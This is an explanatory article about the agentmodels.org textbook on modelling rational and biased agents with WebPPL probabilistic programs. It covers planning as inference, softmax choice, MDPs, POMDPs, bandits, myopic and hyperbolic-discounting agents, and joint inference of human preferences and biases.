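# "Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs": the agentmodels.org textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan

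## What the book is and where it came from, to 2016

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* is a free online textbook about how to model decision makers as short computer programs. It starts with ideally rational agents and moves on to agents with human failings. It also covers the reverse problem of inferring from somebody's actions what they probably wanted. The authors are Owain Evans, then a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Oxford; Andreas Stuhlmüller, then at Stanford; John Salvatier, a software engineer; and Daniel Filan, who joined as a research assistant.

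On his website, Stuhlmüller says the book requires basic programming experience but is otherwise self-contained. That is slightly generous, since by the third chapter it uses mathematical notation for expectations and maximisations. But much of the explanation is in the code. According to GitPedia's *Agentmodels.org*, a machine-made copy of the project's documentation, the site turns every block of code into an editor that runs in the browser, using a build of the language that the maintainers froze in 2019. Readers can change an agent's tastes, or the world it lives in, and run the program again, and many of the exercises consist of doing this.

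### Learning what people value

A machine that serves people needs some account of what they value. This is usually a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. Choosing well then becomes a calculation, though possibly a very long one. The function is hard to obtain, however. Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman point out in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that people act on preferences they can't report as quantities, and mention driving skill and detailed vacation plans. Few drivers could say how many seconds of delay they would accept for a slightly wider gap in traffic, but they make that trade every day, and an observer could estimate it by watching them.

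So behaviour is evidence about values. In the book's third chapter, a character called Tom chooses between an Italian restaurant and a French one. He cares only about eating pizza, and only the Italian restaurant serves it, so he goes there. An observer who doesn't know Tom's tastes can learn about them from this choice. Suppose a pizza lover would go to the Italian restaurant nine times out of ten and a steak lover one time out of ten, and the observer initially thinks Tom is equally likely to be either. After Tom eats there once, the probability that he prefers pizza is 90 percent, and after he eats there again, it is nearly 99 percent.

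The inference depends on what we assume Tom believes. If he wrongly thinks that the two restaurants have swapped menus, the same walk to the Italian place is evidence that he wants steak. An observer therefore needs a model of how beliefs and preferences lead to actions before working back from actions to beliefs and preferences. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning. Machine learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL (ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and looks for good behaviour), and economists use a closely related method called structural estimation.

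Evans and colleagues argue for learning a person's utility function rather than copying their behaviour, because preferences are the lasting cause of behaviour, while the behaviour itself depends on circumstances. Someone who knows only that Tom goes to the Italian restaurant can't predict what he'll do when it closes, but someone who knows he likes pizza can make a decent guess. The same slides list uses for knowledge of preferences, from film and job recommendations to the long-term hope that machines could help people make high-stakes decisions in situations nobody has faced before.

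The book's fifth chapter describes two uses for models of decision making. One is to solve practical problems, preferably optimally and fast, and the other is to learn the preferences and beliefs of humans. A footnote explains how the second use helps the first. Solving practical problems requires a utility function, and a suitable one is often hard to write. The ideal one would reflect what people actually want, so progress in learning human preferences helps provide it.

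### Two research traditions

The machine-learning work starts fairly clearly with *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000. The problem has kept roughly the same form since. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023) define it as determining the reward function an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, together with its sensory inputs if needed and a model of its environment if there is one.

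Ng and Russell saw that this question has too many answers. A reward of zero everywhere makes every course of action optimal, so it fits any behaviour, and many less trivial rewards fit the same data equally well. They therefore added criteria for choosing among the candidates, for instance favouring rewards under which the observed behaviour does much better than the alternatives.

Cognitive scientists arrived at a very similar calculation by studying how people infer each other's thoughts and goals. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people simple animations of a figure moving about a small maze-like world and asked what its goal was. They compared the answers with those of a Bayesian model. The model assumed that the figure planned its route more or less rationally. It started with a prior probability for each possible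 goal and revised those probabilities as the figure moved. Its results closely matched people's answers. The ambiguity that troubled Ng and Russell is less of a problem here, because a Bayesian observer can assign probabilities to several explanations instead of choosing one.

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, note that this branch of cognitive science uses tools familiar to engineers, including probability theory and reinforcement learning. The two fields differed mostly in purpose, since engineers wanted a reward function that a machine could use and psychologists wanted to know whether and how people make the inference.

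Evans and Stuhlmüller had ties to both camps, though their training leaned toward the second. Evans lists a 2010 paper with Baker, Tenenbaum and others on inferring whether one agent means to help or hinder another, and a 2015 MIT dissertation on Bayesian models for inferring preferences. Stuhlmüller earned his doctorate in MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences under Noah Goodman and Tenenbaum, with a thesis whose title, *Modeling cognition with probabilistic programs*, is close to the book's.

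Evans and Stuhlmüller wanted to change the assumption in most IRL work that people choose optimally apart from random errors. Someone who smokes every day and regrets it is making a systematic error, not a random one. In 2015, they and Goodman developed a method that treats systematic errors as part of the model, and the book grew out of that work.

### Probabilistic programs

A probabilistic program makes random choices, so each run may end differently, and the program represents a probability distribution over its possible results. The programmer can also state a fact and see how it changes the distribution.

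The book's first illustration uses three fair coins. Someone tosses all three and reports that exactly two came up heads. How likely is it that the first coin was one of them? In WebPPL, the language of the book, the question takes a few lines:

```
Infer(function() {
  var first = flip(0.5)
  var second = flip(0.5)
  var third = flip(0.5)
  condition(first + second + third === 2)
  return first
})
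```

`flip(0.5)` tosses a fair coin, and heads counts as 1 in the sum. `Infer` goes through every way the program could run, which here means eight equally likely sequences. The `condition` line discards each run in which the stated fact is false. Three runs remain: heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. The first coin is heads in two of the three, so the answer is 2/3, up from 1/2 before the report. The programmer describes how the data came about but doesn't have to code Bayes' rule, because the language does the inference.

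`condition` either keeps a run or rules it out. `factor` instead adds a number to the logarithm of a run's probability, which multiplies the run's weight by *e* (about 2.72) raised to that number. If `factor(first + second + third)` replaces the `condition` line, a run with three heads has weight *e*³, about 20, and a run with three tails has weight 1. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, the first coin is heads with probability *e*/(1 + *e*), or about 0.73. Three tails is still possible, but its probability falls from 12.5 percent, the value for three fair coins, to about 2 percent.

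Scores can also shift the probabilities much more than this. In another of the book's examples, the program draws a number *n* from 0, 1 and 2 with equal chances and then applies `factor(n * n)`. The weights are 1, *e* and *e*⁴, so 2 comes up about 94 percent of the time. `condition` is an extreme `factor` that adds zero to the score of runs that pass and minus infinity to the score of runs that fail. Finite scores are more useful for modelling people, because people tend to choose their better options but don't always do so.

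WebPPL (pronounced "web people") builds these operations into a restricted form of JavaScript, the language that web browsers run. It has no loops, and a program generally can't change a variable's value after setting it, so WebPPL's *Introduction* tells programmers to work through lists with functions instead. Goodman and Stuhlmüller's web book *The Design and Implementation of Probabilistic Programming Languages* (2014) had already explained how WebPPL works.

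The language suits this subject because `Infer` is an ordinary function, so one `Infer` can be nested inside another. If an agent's choice is an inference about which action leads to what it wants, then an observer's reasoning about that agent is an inference that contains the agent's inference. The agent can also be an observer.

The chapter on several agents includes an example in which Alice and Bob want to meet at one of two bars but have lost their phones. Based only on her own preference, Alice goes to the more popular bar with probability 0.55. If her program includes a model of Bob, who has the same preference, and conditions on the two of them ending up in the same place, that probability rises to about 0.60. If Bob also reasons about Alice, and Alice about that Bob, each further layer multiplies the odds by 55/45. At the depth of ten used in the book's code, Alice picks the popular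 bar about 98 percent of the time. The program consists of two short functions that call each other.

This convenience takes a lot of computation. A program that flips twenty coins has more than a million possible runs, and nesting one inference inside another multiplies the work. Storing results for reuse, as the Alice and Bob program does, helps a good deal, but the worlds in the book are still small.

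Writing agents as programs has a further attraction when the agents have biases. Evans and colleagues argue that a program can encode more or less any quirk of decision making, and that inference automatically takes the quirk into account when it inverts the program. A researcher with a new theory of procrastination can then edit the agent without changing the inference code. This is the book's main technical bet, and it depends on the researcher having thought of the right quirk.

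### How the book was made

Evans began writing the book in the spring of 2016. The fullest account of the work is Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute was funding Evans's project "Inferring Human Values: Learning 'Ought', not 'Is'", and the profile gives a recommended amount of $227,212. The textbook was one of several products of that project. Evans worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which credited a second grant, from the investor Alexander Tamas, when it announced the book.

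Kumar gives two motives for the book. The first was to bring IRL to people outside the field, since the authors' conference papers assumed a background in reinforcement learning and inference. They had anecdotal evidence that this kind of writing recruits researchers. Blog posts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had drawn mathematicians and programmers toward AI safety, and *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, an interactive textbook that Goodman co-wrote, had done something similar for probabilistic programming. The second motive was to give specialists working software and the detail that the short papers left out. The software, webppl-agents, is an open-source library that people can use without the book.

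These readers are rather different, and the book's difficulty varies accordingly. The third chapter has pages on Tom's dinner, and the authors admit at the end of it that their notation is overkill for such trivial problems. Later chapters contain inference problems that would take a doctoral student some work.

Evans led the writing of both the text and the library. Filan made substantial contributions, and Salvatier worked on the library, especially its visualisations. Stuhlmüller planned to teach from the material in August 2016 at a summer school on probabilistic programming run by DARPA, the American military's research agency.

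The book's release date is uncertain. GitPedia says it was first published in 2016, while Evans's publication list dates it to 2017, and both dates are defensible. Chapters were online by the time of the September 2016 profile, in which Kumar describes them as reasonably polished but the book as unfinished, with publicity to wait until the authors had added a few more. FHI's announcement is undated, but another FHI update reports that Evans had completed the book and also mentions an essay with Jacob Steinhardt that Evans dates to 2017. By the second quarter of that year, FHI (2017) was reporting that the authors had "further promoted" the book, so it had already launched. Most likely, a draft was public during 2016 and the finished book was announced around the turn of the year or early in 2017.

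### The chapters

After the introductory material on WebPPL, the third chapter shows how to build agents that plan. It starts with single choices like Tom's, then covers sequences of choices, many set on a grid of squares, in which the agent knows the state of the world. Later sub-chapters cover worlds in which part of the state is hidden. Chapter four, "Reasoning about Agents", inverts these models to infer preferences from actions.

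Chapter five covers how real people depart from the ideal. Two of its sub-chapters deal with time inconsistency, the tendency to make a plan and then abandon it when temptation is near. Another covers agents that save effort by looking only a short way ahead, and the last two show how to estimate an agent's biases and preferences together. Alice and Bob appear in chapter seven, which also has a program for tic-tac-toe and a small model of how listeners interpret the word "some". Chapter eight is a guide to the library.

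The authors never completed everything they had planned. According to GitPedia, stub chapters appear in the table of contents as titles without links. The published chapters are also unfinished in places. The source text of chapter seven still contains a hidden note to add more explanation, or at least some links, to the section on language.

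## How the book builds agents that plan

The third chapter solves Tom's choice of restaurant with two different programs. The first computes the utility of eating at each restaurant and picks the one with the higher utility. The second uses the same method as the three-coin example. It draws a restaurant at random, conditions on Tom eating pizza, and returns the restaurant. Conditioning rules out every run that began at the French restaurant, so the answer is Italian with probability 1. This method is called planning as inference because the programmer assumes a good outcome and infers the action that led to it.

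This is an indirect way to choose dinner, but it produces a probability distribution over actions. An observer will later need that distribution to work out how likely some behaviour was.

### A single choice

The book then makes the outcome of Tom's evening uncertain. He now cares only about the quality of the meal, which can be good or bad at either restaurant.

| | Bad (−10) | Good (6) | Spectacular (8) | Expected utility |
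|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 20% | 60% | 20% | 3.2 |
| French | 5% | 90% | 5% | 5.3 |

Conditioning on the best outcome now gives bad advice. Spectacular meals are four times as common at the Italian restaurant, so a program that assumed a spectacular meal would send Tom there 80 percent of the time and ignore the bad nights. The book therefore swaps `condition` for `factor` and scores each action by its expected utility, EU, multiplied by a number alpha. The probability of choosing action *a* in state *s* is then

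```
C(a; s) ∝ exp(alpha × EU(a))
```

This is the softmax rule. The French restaurant is better by 2.1, and *e* to the power 2.1 is about 8.2, so at alpha = 1 Tom picks it with odds of 8.2 to 1, or about 89 percent of the time. At alpha = 0 he picks it half the time, and at alpha = 2 more than 98 percent of the time. As alpha grows without limit, the probability that he picks it approaches 100 percent.

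The rule depends only on differences in utility, and doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling alpha. So an observer can't tell whether Tom has strong tastes and chooses carelessly or has mild tastes and chooses carefully, unless they fix either alpha or the scale of the utilities.

The order of operations also matters. The book's program averages utility over the possible meals in an inner `Infer`, then exponentiates the result. A shorter program could skip the inner inference and apply `factor` to the utility of each simulated meal. That would exponentiate before averaging, which gives lucky meals far too much weight, and Tom would choose the Italian restaurant 62 percent of the time. Researchers who treat reinforcement learning as inference commonly take a similar shortcut and weight whole trajectories by their exponentiated rewards, as Tolpin and Dobkin (2021) note in *Bob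 and Alice Go to a Bar*. They propose starting from preferences stated as probabilities and deriving rewards from those. The book keeps ordinary expected utility, which requires nesting one inference inside another.

The book adds noise to its agents' choices because a model of an agent that never errs would assign probability zero to much of what people do. It uses softmax noise because softmax is mathematically convenient, psychologists had tested it on human choices, and inverse reinforcement learning researchers already used it. For a very nearly optimal agent, the book sets the softmax parameter alpha to 100 or 1,000.

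The chapter ends with the Monty Hall puzzle as an exercise. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to show a goat, and the contestant may then switch. If the car is worth 10, switching is worth 6.7 on average and staying 3.3, so a softmax contestant with alpha set to 1 switches about 97 percent of the time.

### Choices that depend on later choices

Walking toward a restaurant is worthwhile only if you will keep going once you are halfway there. The book compares planning to a game in which the other player is the agent's future self.

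Its formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, the actions available in each, a transition function that gives the next state (or a distribution over next states), and a utility for each state and action. The agent always knows which state it is in. The value of an action is what it yields now plus the average of what follows:

```
EU_s[a] = U(s, a) + E( EU_s'[a'] )
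```

Here *s'* is the next state and *a'* is the action the agent will choose when it gets there. The definition is circular in a harmless way, since choices depend on expected utilities, which depend on later choices, until time runs out. The code has the same shape. In the simplest example an agent starts at 0 on a number line, can step left, step right or stay put, and earns one point for each moment it stands on 3. In condensed form:

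```
var choose = function(place, stepsLeft) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var move = uniformDraw([-1, 0, 1])
    factor(100 * value(place, move, stepsLeft))
    return move
  })
}

var value = function(place, move, stepsLeft) {
  var now = (place === 3) ? 1 : 0
  if (stepsLeft === 1) { return now }
  return now + expectation(Infer(function() {
    var next = place + move
    var nextMove = sample(choose(next, stepsLeft - 1))
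    return value(next, nextMove, stepsLeft - 1)
  }))
}
```

With `stepsLeft` at 4, the agent has just enough time to reach 3, so it must step right every time. It does so with alpha at 100, as here, but with alpha at 1 it steps right on its first move only 40 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing among three options. It expects to make mistakes later, which lowers the value it assigns to heading for 3. The chance of stepping right rises to 47 percent if it reaches 1 and to 58 percent if it reaches 2.

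`value` contains the agent's forecast of how it will behave. The forecast is correct for the agents in chapter three. Most of the biased agents in chapter five come from changing this one part of the program so that the agent predicts its future choices wrongly.

In the chapter on several agents, an agent simulates an opponent's choices the way earlier agents simulated those of their future selves. The tic-tac-toe player scores a win as 10, a draw as 0 and a loss as −10, and simulates the rest of the game with both sides taking turns and choosing moves with the same softmax function.

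As written, the number-line program is very slow. The agent can stay, go left or go right at each step, so planning ten steps ahead means following 3¹⁰, or 59,049, paths, which end in only 21 different places. Nearly all of this work is repeated. For example, there are three ways to be back at 0 after two steps (stay twice, go left and return, or go right and return), and the program plans afresh from 0 each time.

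Memoization avoids this repeated work by storing the result of each function call and looking it up when the same inputs recur. In WebPPL, the programmer wraps both functions in `dp.cache`. The runtime then grows with the number of distinct combinations of place and time left, so it becomes polynomial in the number of states and the length of the plan. Caching is safe here because `choose` returns a whole distribution, which is always the same for the same inputs. Caching the function that simulates an actual walk would be a mistake, because every later simulation would replay the first one.

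With memoization, the agent can handle a small map. Bob leaves work and wants dinner, and within walking distance are a vegetarian place with a utility of 3, a noodle shop with a utility of 2, and two branches of a doughnut chain with a utility of 1 each. Each step lowers his utility by 0.1. The vegetarian place is the farthest, at seven steps, but has the highest net utility at 2.3, compared with 1.5 for noodles and 0.6 for the nearer doughnut shop. An exercise asks the reader to send Bob to that doughnut shop by changing his utilities. One way is to make him love doughnuts. Another is to raise the penalty per step above 1, so that he goes there because it's close, even though he likes the food least. Both changes produce the same route, which makes it hard to infer his tastes from the route alone.

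### Noise in the world and noise in the agent

The book uses a hiking problem to distinguish the randomness that softmax adds to an agent's choices from randomness in the world. Alice starts at the left side of a five-by-five grid and can climb an eastern peak worth 10 points or a western one worth 1. A steep hill runs along the bottom of the map, and falling down it loses her 10 points and ends the hike. The short route to the eastern peak takes five steps, four of them along the edge of the drop, while the northern route takes nine.

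On dry ground, Alice takes the short route. The book then makes the path muddy, so that each step has a 0.1 probability of sending her to the side of her intended direction. She now takes a detour, moving up first instead of right. If half the slips on the edge go downhill, the four exposed steps give her nearly a one in five chance of falling. A fall leaves her 20 points worse off than reaching the peak, while the detour loses her only 0.4 points more than the short route.

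Lowering alpha has a different effect from adding mud, because mud is part of the world and any sensible hiker plans around it, while alpha is a property of Alice. At alpha = 1, an agent choosing between two moves takes one that is 0.2 points worse about 45 percent of the time, and one that is 20 points worse about twice in a billion choices. A softmax hiker therefore wanders when little is at stake and, in the book's phrase, "pulls themself together" at the cliff. Some people behave this way, but people also make large mistakes on important matters, which are almost impossible under softmax with a fixed alpha.

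The muddy version also shows that the recursion computes the best action in every state Alice could reach, including the ones she is trying to stay out of. If she means to go up but slips right, onto the edge she wanted to avoid, the program has already computed what she should do next. This complete set of best actions is called a policy, and it contains much more than a plan in the everyday sense.

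The code for the agents is long by this point, so later chapters load it from the companion library, *webppl-agents*. The library has constructors for MDP and POMDP agents and for gridworld and bandit environments, and a function that draws the grids.

### When part of the world is hidden

Bob knew which restaurants were open, but a visitor to the city might not. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent can't see the whole state and has to infer the rest from observations.

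Such an agent carries a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. In the version in Evans and colleagues, the agent multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of the observation in that state, *p*(*s*|*o*) ∝ *p*(*s*)*p*(*o*|*s*). If the agent's actions can change the state, it must also allow for the change. The book's update, with *b* for the old belief and *b'* for the new one, is

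```
b'(s') ∝ O(s', a, o) × Σ_s T(s, a, s') b(s)
```

The sum gives the predicted probability of the new state after action *a*, and the term O, the probability of seeing *o* in that state, adjusts this prediction for the observation. The WebPPL program for this is a few lines long. It draws a state from the old belief, simulates the next state and what the agent would observe there, and conditions on the simulated observation matching the actual one.

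The agent only needs to remember its current belief. Course slides from MIT (2026) give this as a theorem: given the current belief, past actions and observations add nothing to predictions about the future. A POMDP agent can therefore plan much as an MDP agent does, with beliefs in place of states. When it simulates a future, it also simulates what it would observe and how it would update its belief. This gives information a value, so the agent may take extra steps to gather it.

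Bandit problems are the simplest case. Each option is called an "arm", after slot machines. The hidden state is how much reward each arm gives, which the agent can learn only by pulling it. In one example, a skier picks a destination every year for ten years. Tahoe is worth 1 for certain, Switzerland is worth 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chances, and Chile is probably worth 0 but has a 10 percent chance of being worth 5.

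On average a trip to Chile is worth 0.5, half as much as Tahoe. But if Chile turns out well, the skier can go back nine times. On average, trying it in the first year loses 0.5 compared with Tahoe but gains 3.6 over the remaining nine years. The optimal agent goes to Chile, then to Switzerland, discovers that their true values are 0 and 0.5, and spends the last eight years at Tahoe. It would have scored more by going to Tahoe every year, but it couldn't have known that in advance.

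Exact planning of this kind soon becomes infeasible. With two arms that either give a reward or don't, each pull has four possible outcomes, so ten pulls have about a million possible histories. Memoization helps a lot because the agent only has to track the wins and losses on each arm, and ten pulls of two arms produce just 286 possible tallies. With ten arms there are about 20 million. Some bandit problems can be solved more efficiently. John Gittins showed in the 1970s that when arms are independent and the agent discounts future rewards exponentially over an endless horizon, it can score each arm separately and pull the one with the highest score. The book's claim that even bandits are intractable is therefore too broad. POMDPs in general have no such shortcut. Beliefs are continuous, and the space of beliefs grows exponentially with the number of states, according to a paper on the R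 package *Pomdp*, so problems of realistic size usually need approximate methods.

The book's chapter on reinforcement learning describes posterior-sampling reinforcement learning, a method that takes little computation, for agents that don't know the rules of their MDP. The agent holds a probability distribution over possible worlds. At the start of each episode, it draws one world at random, computes the best policy for it, and follows that policy until the episode ends, as if that world were the real one. Then it updates the distribution based on what it saw. In the book's demonstration, the reward is in one of 16 grid cells, and the agent has ten episodes of eight steps to find it. The agent explores at first because it draws a different cell each time, then goes straight to the reward once it has enough evidence for the draws to agree. The program needs little new code because it reuses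 the MDP agent's planner and the POMDP agent's belief update.

That agent still starts from a handwritten list of possible worlds. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025) describes a way to automate this step. A language model proposes short probabilistic programs for the parts of a POMDP, then revises them after the system checks them against observed data. The tests included gridworld tasks and a mobile robot searching for an object.

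### Agents that look only a short way ahead

People regularly face POMDPs and can't be solving them exactly, so the book introduces two myopic agents, each of which ignores part of the future.

The Reward-myopic agent has a cutoff, written C_g. It takes whatever action would be best if the world ended C_g steps from now, then replans at the next step. With a cutoff of five, it plans only five steps ahead even if the problem lasts 1,000 steps. This approach fails whenever things get worse before they get better, as on a climb that grows more exhausting until the summit. One workaround is to add artificial rewards along the way.

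But even the extreme version with C_g = 1 does well on bandits. In the book's test, one arm pays 1.5 a quarter of the time and the other pays 1 half the time, so the second arm is better, averaging 0.5 per pull against 0.375. Because of its prior, the agent wrongly values the first arm at 0.75 and usually starts by pulling it. Three times out of four it gets nothing, and a single failure lowers its estimate to 0.375, below the other arm. Over 100 trials, its average reward is close to what it would earn if it knew the odds from the start.

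This process corrects overestimates, because the agent pulls overrated arms and gets less than it expected, but it doesn't correct underestimates. A perfectly greedy agent would never visit Chile and so would never learn what Chile is worth. The agent in the test visits Chile only because its choices are noisy. With alpha at 10, it still pulls the arm that looks worse about a fifth of the time when the estimates differ by only 0.125. The book introduced softmax noise as a model of human error, but here the noise also makes the agent explore.

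The Update-myopic agent counts every future reward but assumes that it will stop learning after C_m steps. In the belief update above, it leaves out the factor O for any imagined observation beyond the cutoff. With an infinite cutoff, it is the optimal agent. With C_m = 1, it values each arm as if it could pull it once, learn from the result, and then commit to one arm. By that calculation, the skier's ten years are worth 13.1 if they begin with Chile, 12.25 if they begin with Switzerland and 10 at Tahoe, so the agent tries Chile first, as the optimal agent does. After Chile disappoints, it uses the same reasoning to choose Switzerland, and then returns to Tahoe.

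The book compares the Update-myopic and optimal agents on two-armed bandits and finds similar scores, while the myopic agent's runtime grows more slowly with the number of trials. The comparison is small, with ten runs of five pulls each, and an exercise asks readers how they would get stronger evidence. For a model of people, matching human behavior matters more than scoring well, and the book cites work in which myopic updating fits human play on bandits well.

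Bandit problems suit an agent that looks only one step ahead, because every arm is one pull away and the agent can see the value of everything there is to learn. In the book's Restaurant Search problem, some of the useful information is more than one step away. A visitor without a phone knows that restaurant A has quality 3, while B and C could be anything from 0 to 5. D and E are farther away. One of them is superb (5) and the other is terrible (0), and the visitor can tell which is which only by walking up and looking inside.

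The optimal agent walks to D and E, looks, and eats at the superb one, for a total of 5 minus a few hundredths for the walk. An Update-myopic agent whose cutoff falls before it gets there sees no point in the trip, because it assumes that it will still be unable to tell D and E apart when it arrives. That makes each worth 2.5 on average, less than the 3 it can have at A, so it eats at A or looks into a closer restaurant. Looking into B, for instance, is worth 3.5 before subtracting the penalty for walking, if the agent can still go back to A.

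In fact the agent keeps updating its beliefs at every step, whatever it assumed beforehand, so its mistake is a false prediction about itself. The book points out that the Naive hyperbolic discounter makes the same kind of mistake when it wrongly expects to keep today's preferences tomorrow.

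## How the book models bias and infers preferences

Softmax agents make random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic. The book's fifth chapter gives the example of Fred, who smokes every day even though he has tried several times to quit and still wants to. He knows the health effects and knows from experience what the cravings are like.

A softmax agent choosing between two options picks the better one at least half the time, however low its alpha. If not smoking were the better option for Fred, the probability of him smoking thirty days in a row would be less than one in a billion. An observer who allows only for random error will therefore conclude that Fred prefers to smoke.

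False beliefs don't explain Fred either, since he is well informed. In a footnote, the authors consider whether he might briefly believe that smoking is worthwhile, then drop the belief after his cigarette. They reply that a POMDP agent changes its beliefs only when it observes something, whereas a craving changes what Fred wants and tells him nothing about the world. (A craving might tell him how unpleasant the next hour will be, but he has been through enough of them to know that already.)

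The chapter also describes students who always plan to finish early but always finish just before the deadline, and people who get long division wrong in important exams. These errors are predictable, and the people who make them aren't erratic in everything else they do, whereas a low alpha would imply that they are.

The authors divide such errors into bounds and biases. Bounds come from limited time and memory, which any agent has. Biases are errors on problems that are trivial for a simple computer. The authors don't insist on the distinction, since many biases may be shortcuts for coping with bounds. The book models bounds mainly with myopic agents and biases mainly with time-inconsistent ones.

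### Hyperbolic discounting

A hyperbolic discounter multiplies the value of a reward *d* days away by 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* sets how steeply value falls with delay. With *k* = 2, a reward tomorrow is worth a third as much as the same reward today. An extra day's delay therefore greatly reduces the value of an immediate reward but barely changes the value of one a month away.

| Choice | Value of $100 | Value of $110 | Preferred |
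|---|---|---|---|
| $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 | 1.64 | 1.75 | $110 |
| $100 now or $110 tomorrow | 100 | 37 | $100 |
| $100 in 4 days or $110 in 5 | 11.1 | 10 | $100 |

The top two rows describe the same pair of payments, first from a month away and then on the day the $100 is available. Someone who had planned to wait for the $110 now takes the $100.

An exponential discounter multiplies a payment's value by the same factor for each day of delay, so the relative value of two payments on fixed dates never changes. If the factor is one half, $110 is always worth 55 percent as much as $100 paid a day earlier, and the person chooses the $100 no matter when they are asked. This is very impatient but consistent. The book cites a 1955 proof by Robert Strotz that, in continuous time, only exponential discounting is consistent in this way.

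The bottom row is an exercise from the book. The book's text after the exercise treats it as a case of reversal, but at *k* = 2 the agent prefers the $100 from the start. At that *k*, a reversal occurs only if the $100 is at least ten days away. With delays of four and five days, it occurs only if *k* is between 0.1 and about 0.17.

### Naive and Sophisticated agents

Discounting alone doesn't determine what someone will do over several steps, because a plan includes a forecast of one's own later choices. Evans and colleagues add a delay *d* to the planning equations, which counts how far ahead the agent is looking:

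```
C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(alpha × EU_s,d[a])

EU_s,d[a] = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E( EU_s',d+1[a'] )

Naive:          a' ~ C(s', d + 1)
Sophisticated:  a' ~ C(s', 0)
```

Both agents set *d* to 0 when they choose. The Sophisticated agent also uses 0 when it simulates a later choice, so it predicts that choice correctly. The Naive agent uses *d* + 1, so it in effect assumes that its later self will still measure delays from today. In the program, the two agents differ only in the argument passed in a single function call.

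The book shows the difference by returning to Bob's walk to dinner. Each restaurant now has an immediate utility, for how the food tastes, and a delayed one, for how Bob feels a step later. The southern doughnut branch is four steps from his starting point, the northern branch five, and the vegetarian place seven. A Naive Bob ends up at the northern doughnut branch. A Sophisticated Bob takes a nine-step detour to avoid this branch and eats at the vegetarian place.

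One exercise in the book is to find a single set of utilities that produces both routes. One solution is to set *k* to 1, give doughnuts a utility of 10 on arrival and the vegetarian meal 24 one step after arrival, and make all other utilities negligible. At the start, the vegetarian meal is worth 24/9, or 2.67, against 2 for the southern branch and 1.67 for the northern one, so Naive Bob heads for the vegetarian place. Four steps later, he is next to the northern branch. The doughnut is now worth 5 and the vegetarian meal 4.8, so he goes in. He has passed up an identical doughnut closer to where he started, which a consistent planner without noise would never do.

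Sophisticated Bob predicts this, so he values the direct route, which would lead him to the northern branch, at 1.67. He values the detour at 24/11, or about 2.18, slightly more than going straight to the southern branch.

Small changes to these numbers would change the behaviour. If the vegetarian meal is worth less than 22.5, Sophisticated Bob settles for the southern branch, and if it is worth more than 25, both Bobs walk past the doughnuts. Because the behaviour requires such a narrow range of tastes, it is unlikely in advance, and an observer should take that into account when explaining it.

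### Inferring preferences and biases together

Bob's observer doesn't know his tastes, or whether he discounts, or what he believes about the restaurants. The book's solution is joint inference, which estimates all of these from the same behaviour. It describes an agent θ by six parameters:

- *U*, its utility function
- alpha, its softmax parameter
- *b*₀, its initial belief about the state of the world
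- *k*, its discount constant
- ν, which marks it as Naive or Sophisticated
- *C*, its cutoff if it is myopic

An agent with *k* = 0 and no cutoff is the optimal planner of the earlier chapters, up to softmax noise, so the larger model contains the standard one. After a series of actions *a*ᵢ in states *s*ᵢ, the observer's posterior is

```
P(θ | behaviour) ∝ P(θ) × Π_i P(a_i | s_i, b_i, U, alpha, k, ν, C)
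```

Each factor in the product is the softmax probability that this agent would take the action it took. The observer knows what the agent saw at each step, so can rerun its belief updates to get each *b*ᵢ. A candidate gains probability if it makes the whole record likely. If the record looks like optimal planning, the observer can conclude that the agent has no bias.

Evans had already written agents with false beliefs and time inconsistency as programs in his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* (2015). Among other things, the book adds myopic agents and worked examples in which assuming that the agent is optimal leads to mistaken inferences.

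### The procrastinator

In one of these examples, an agent has a deadline and can work or wait each day. Working lowers the agent's utility by 1 and brings a reward the next day, and each day of waiting reduces the reward by 0.1.

Suppose the reward is 4. An agent that doesn't discount works at once, because waiting only loses it money. For a Naive agent with *k* = 2, the calculation on the first day is

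```
work today:     -1   + 4.0/3 = 0.33
work tomorrow:  -1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45
```

Working tomorrow looks better, so the agent waits. The next day it makes nearly the same calculation and waits again. With the book's ten-day deadline, it waits eight times. By its last chance, the reward has fallen to 3.2. Working is then worth 0.07 and giving up is worth 0, so the agent does the job.

A Sophisticated agent with the same numbers works on the second day, because it predicts that if it waits then, it will keep waiting until the fifth day, which is worse than working right away. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999), the economics paper that the Naive and Sophisticated agents come from, likewise finds that sophistication reduces procrastination when a task has an immediate cost. It also finds that sophistication makes people more prone to act too soon when the reward is immediate.

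The book then reverses the problem. An observer sees someone wait day after day and estimates how much they care about the reward. In condensed form, the program is

```
Infer(function() {
  var reward = uniformDraw([0.5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8])
  var alpha = sample(alphaPrior)
  var k = uniformDraw([0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4])
  var agent = makeAgent(reward, alpha, k)
  map(function(day) {
    observe(agent.act(day.state, 0), day.action)
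  }, record)
  return reward
})
```

`alphaPrior` is a distribution over five values from 0.1 to 1,000. `observe` multiplies the weight of a run by the probability of the recorded action. The book compares this model with one that fixes *k* at 0, which assumes an optimal agent with softmax noise.

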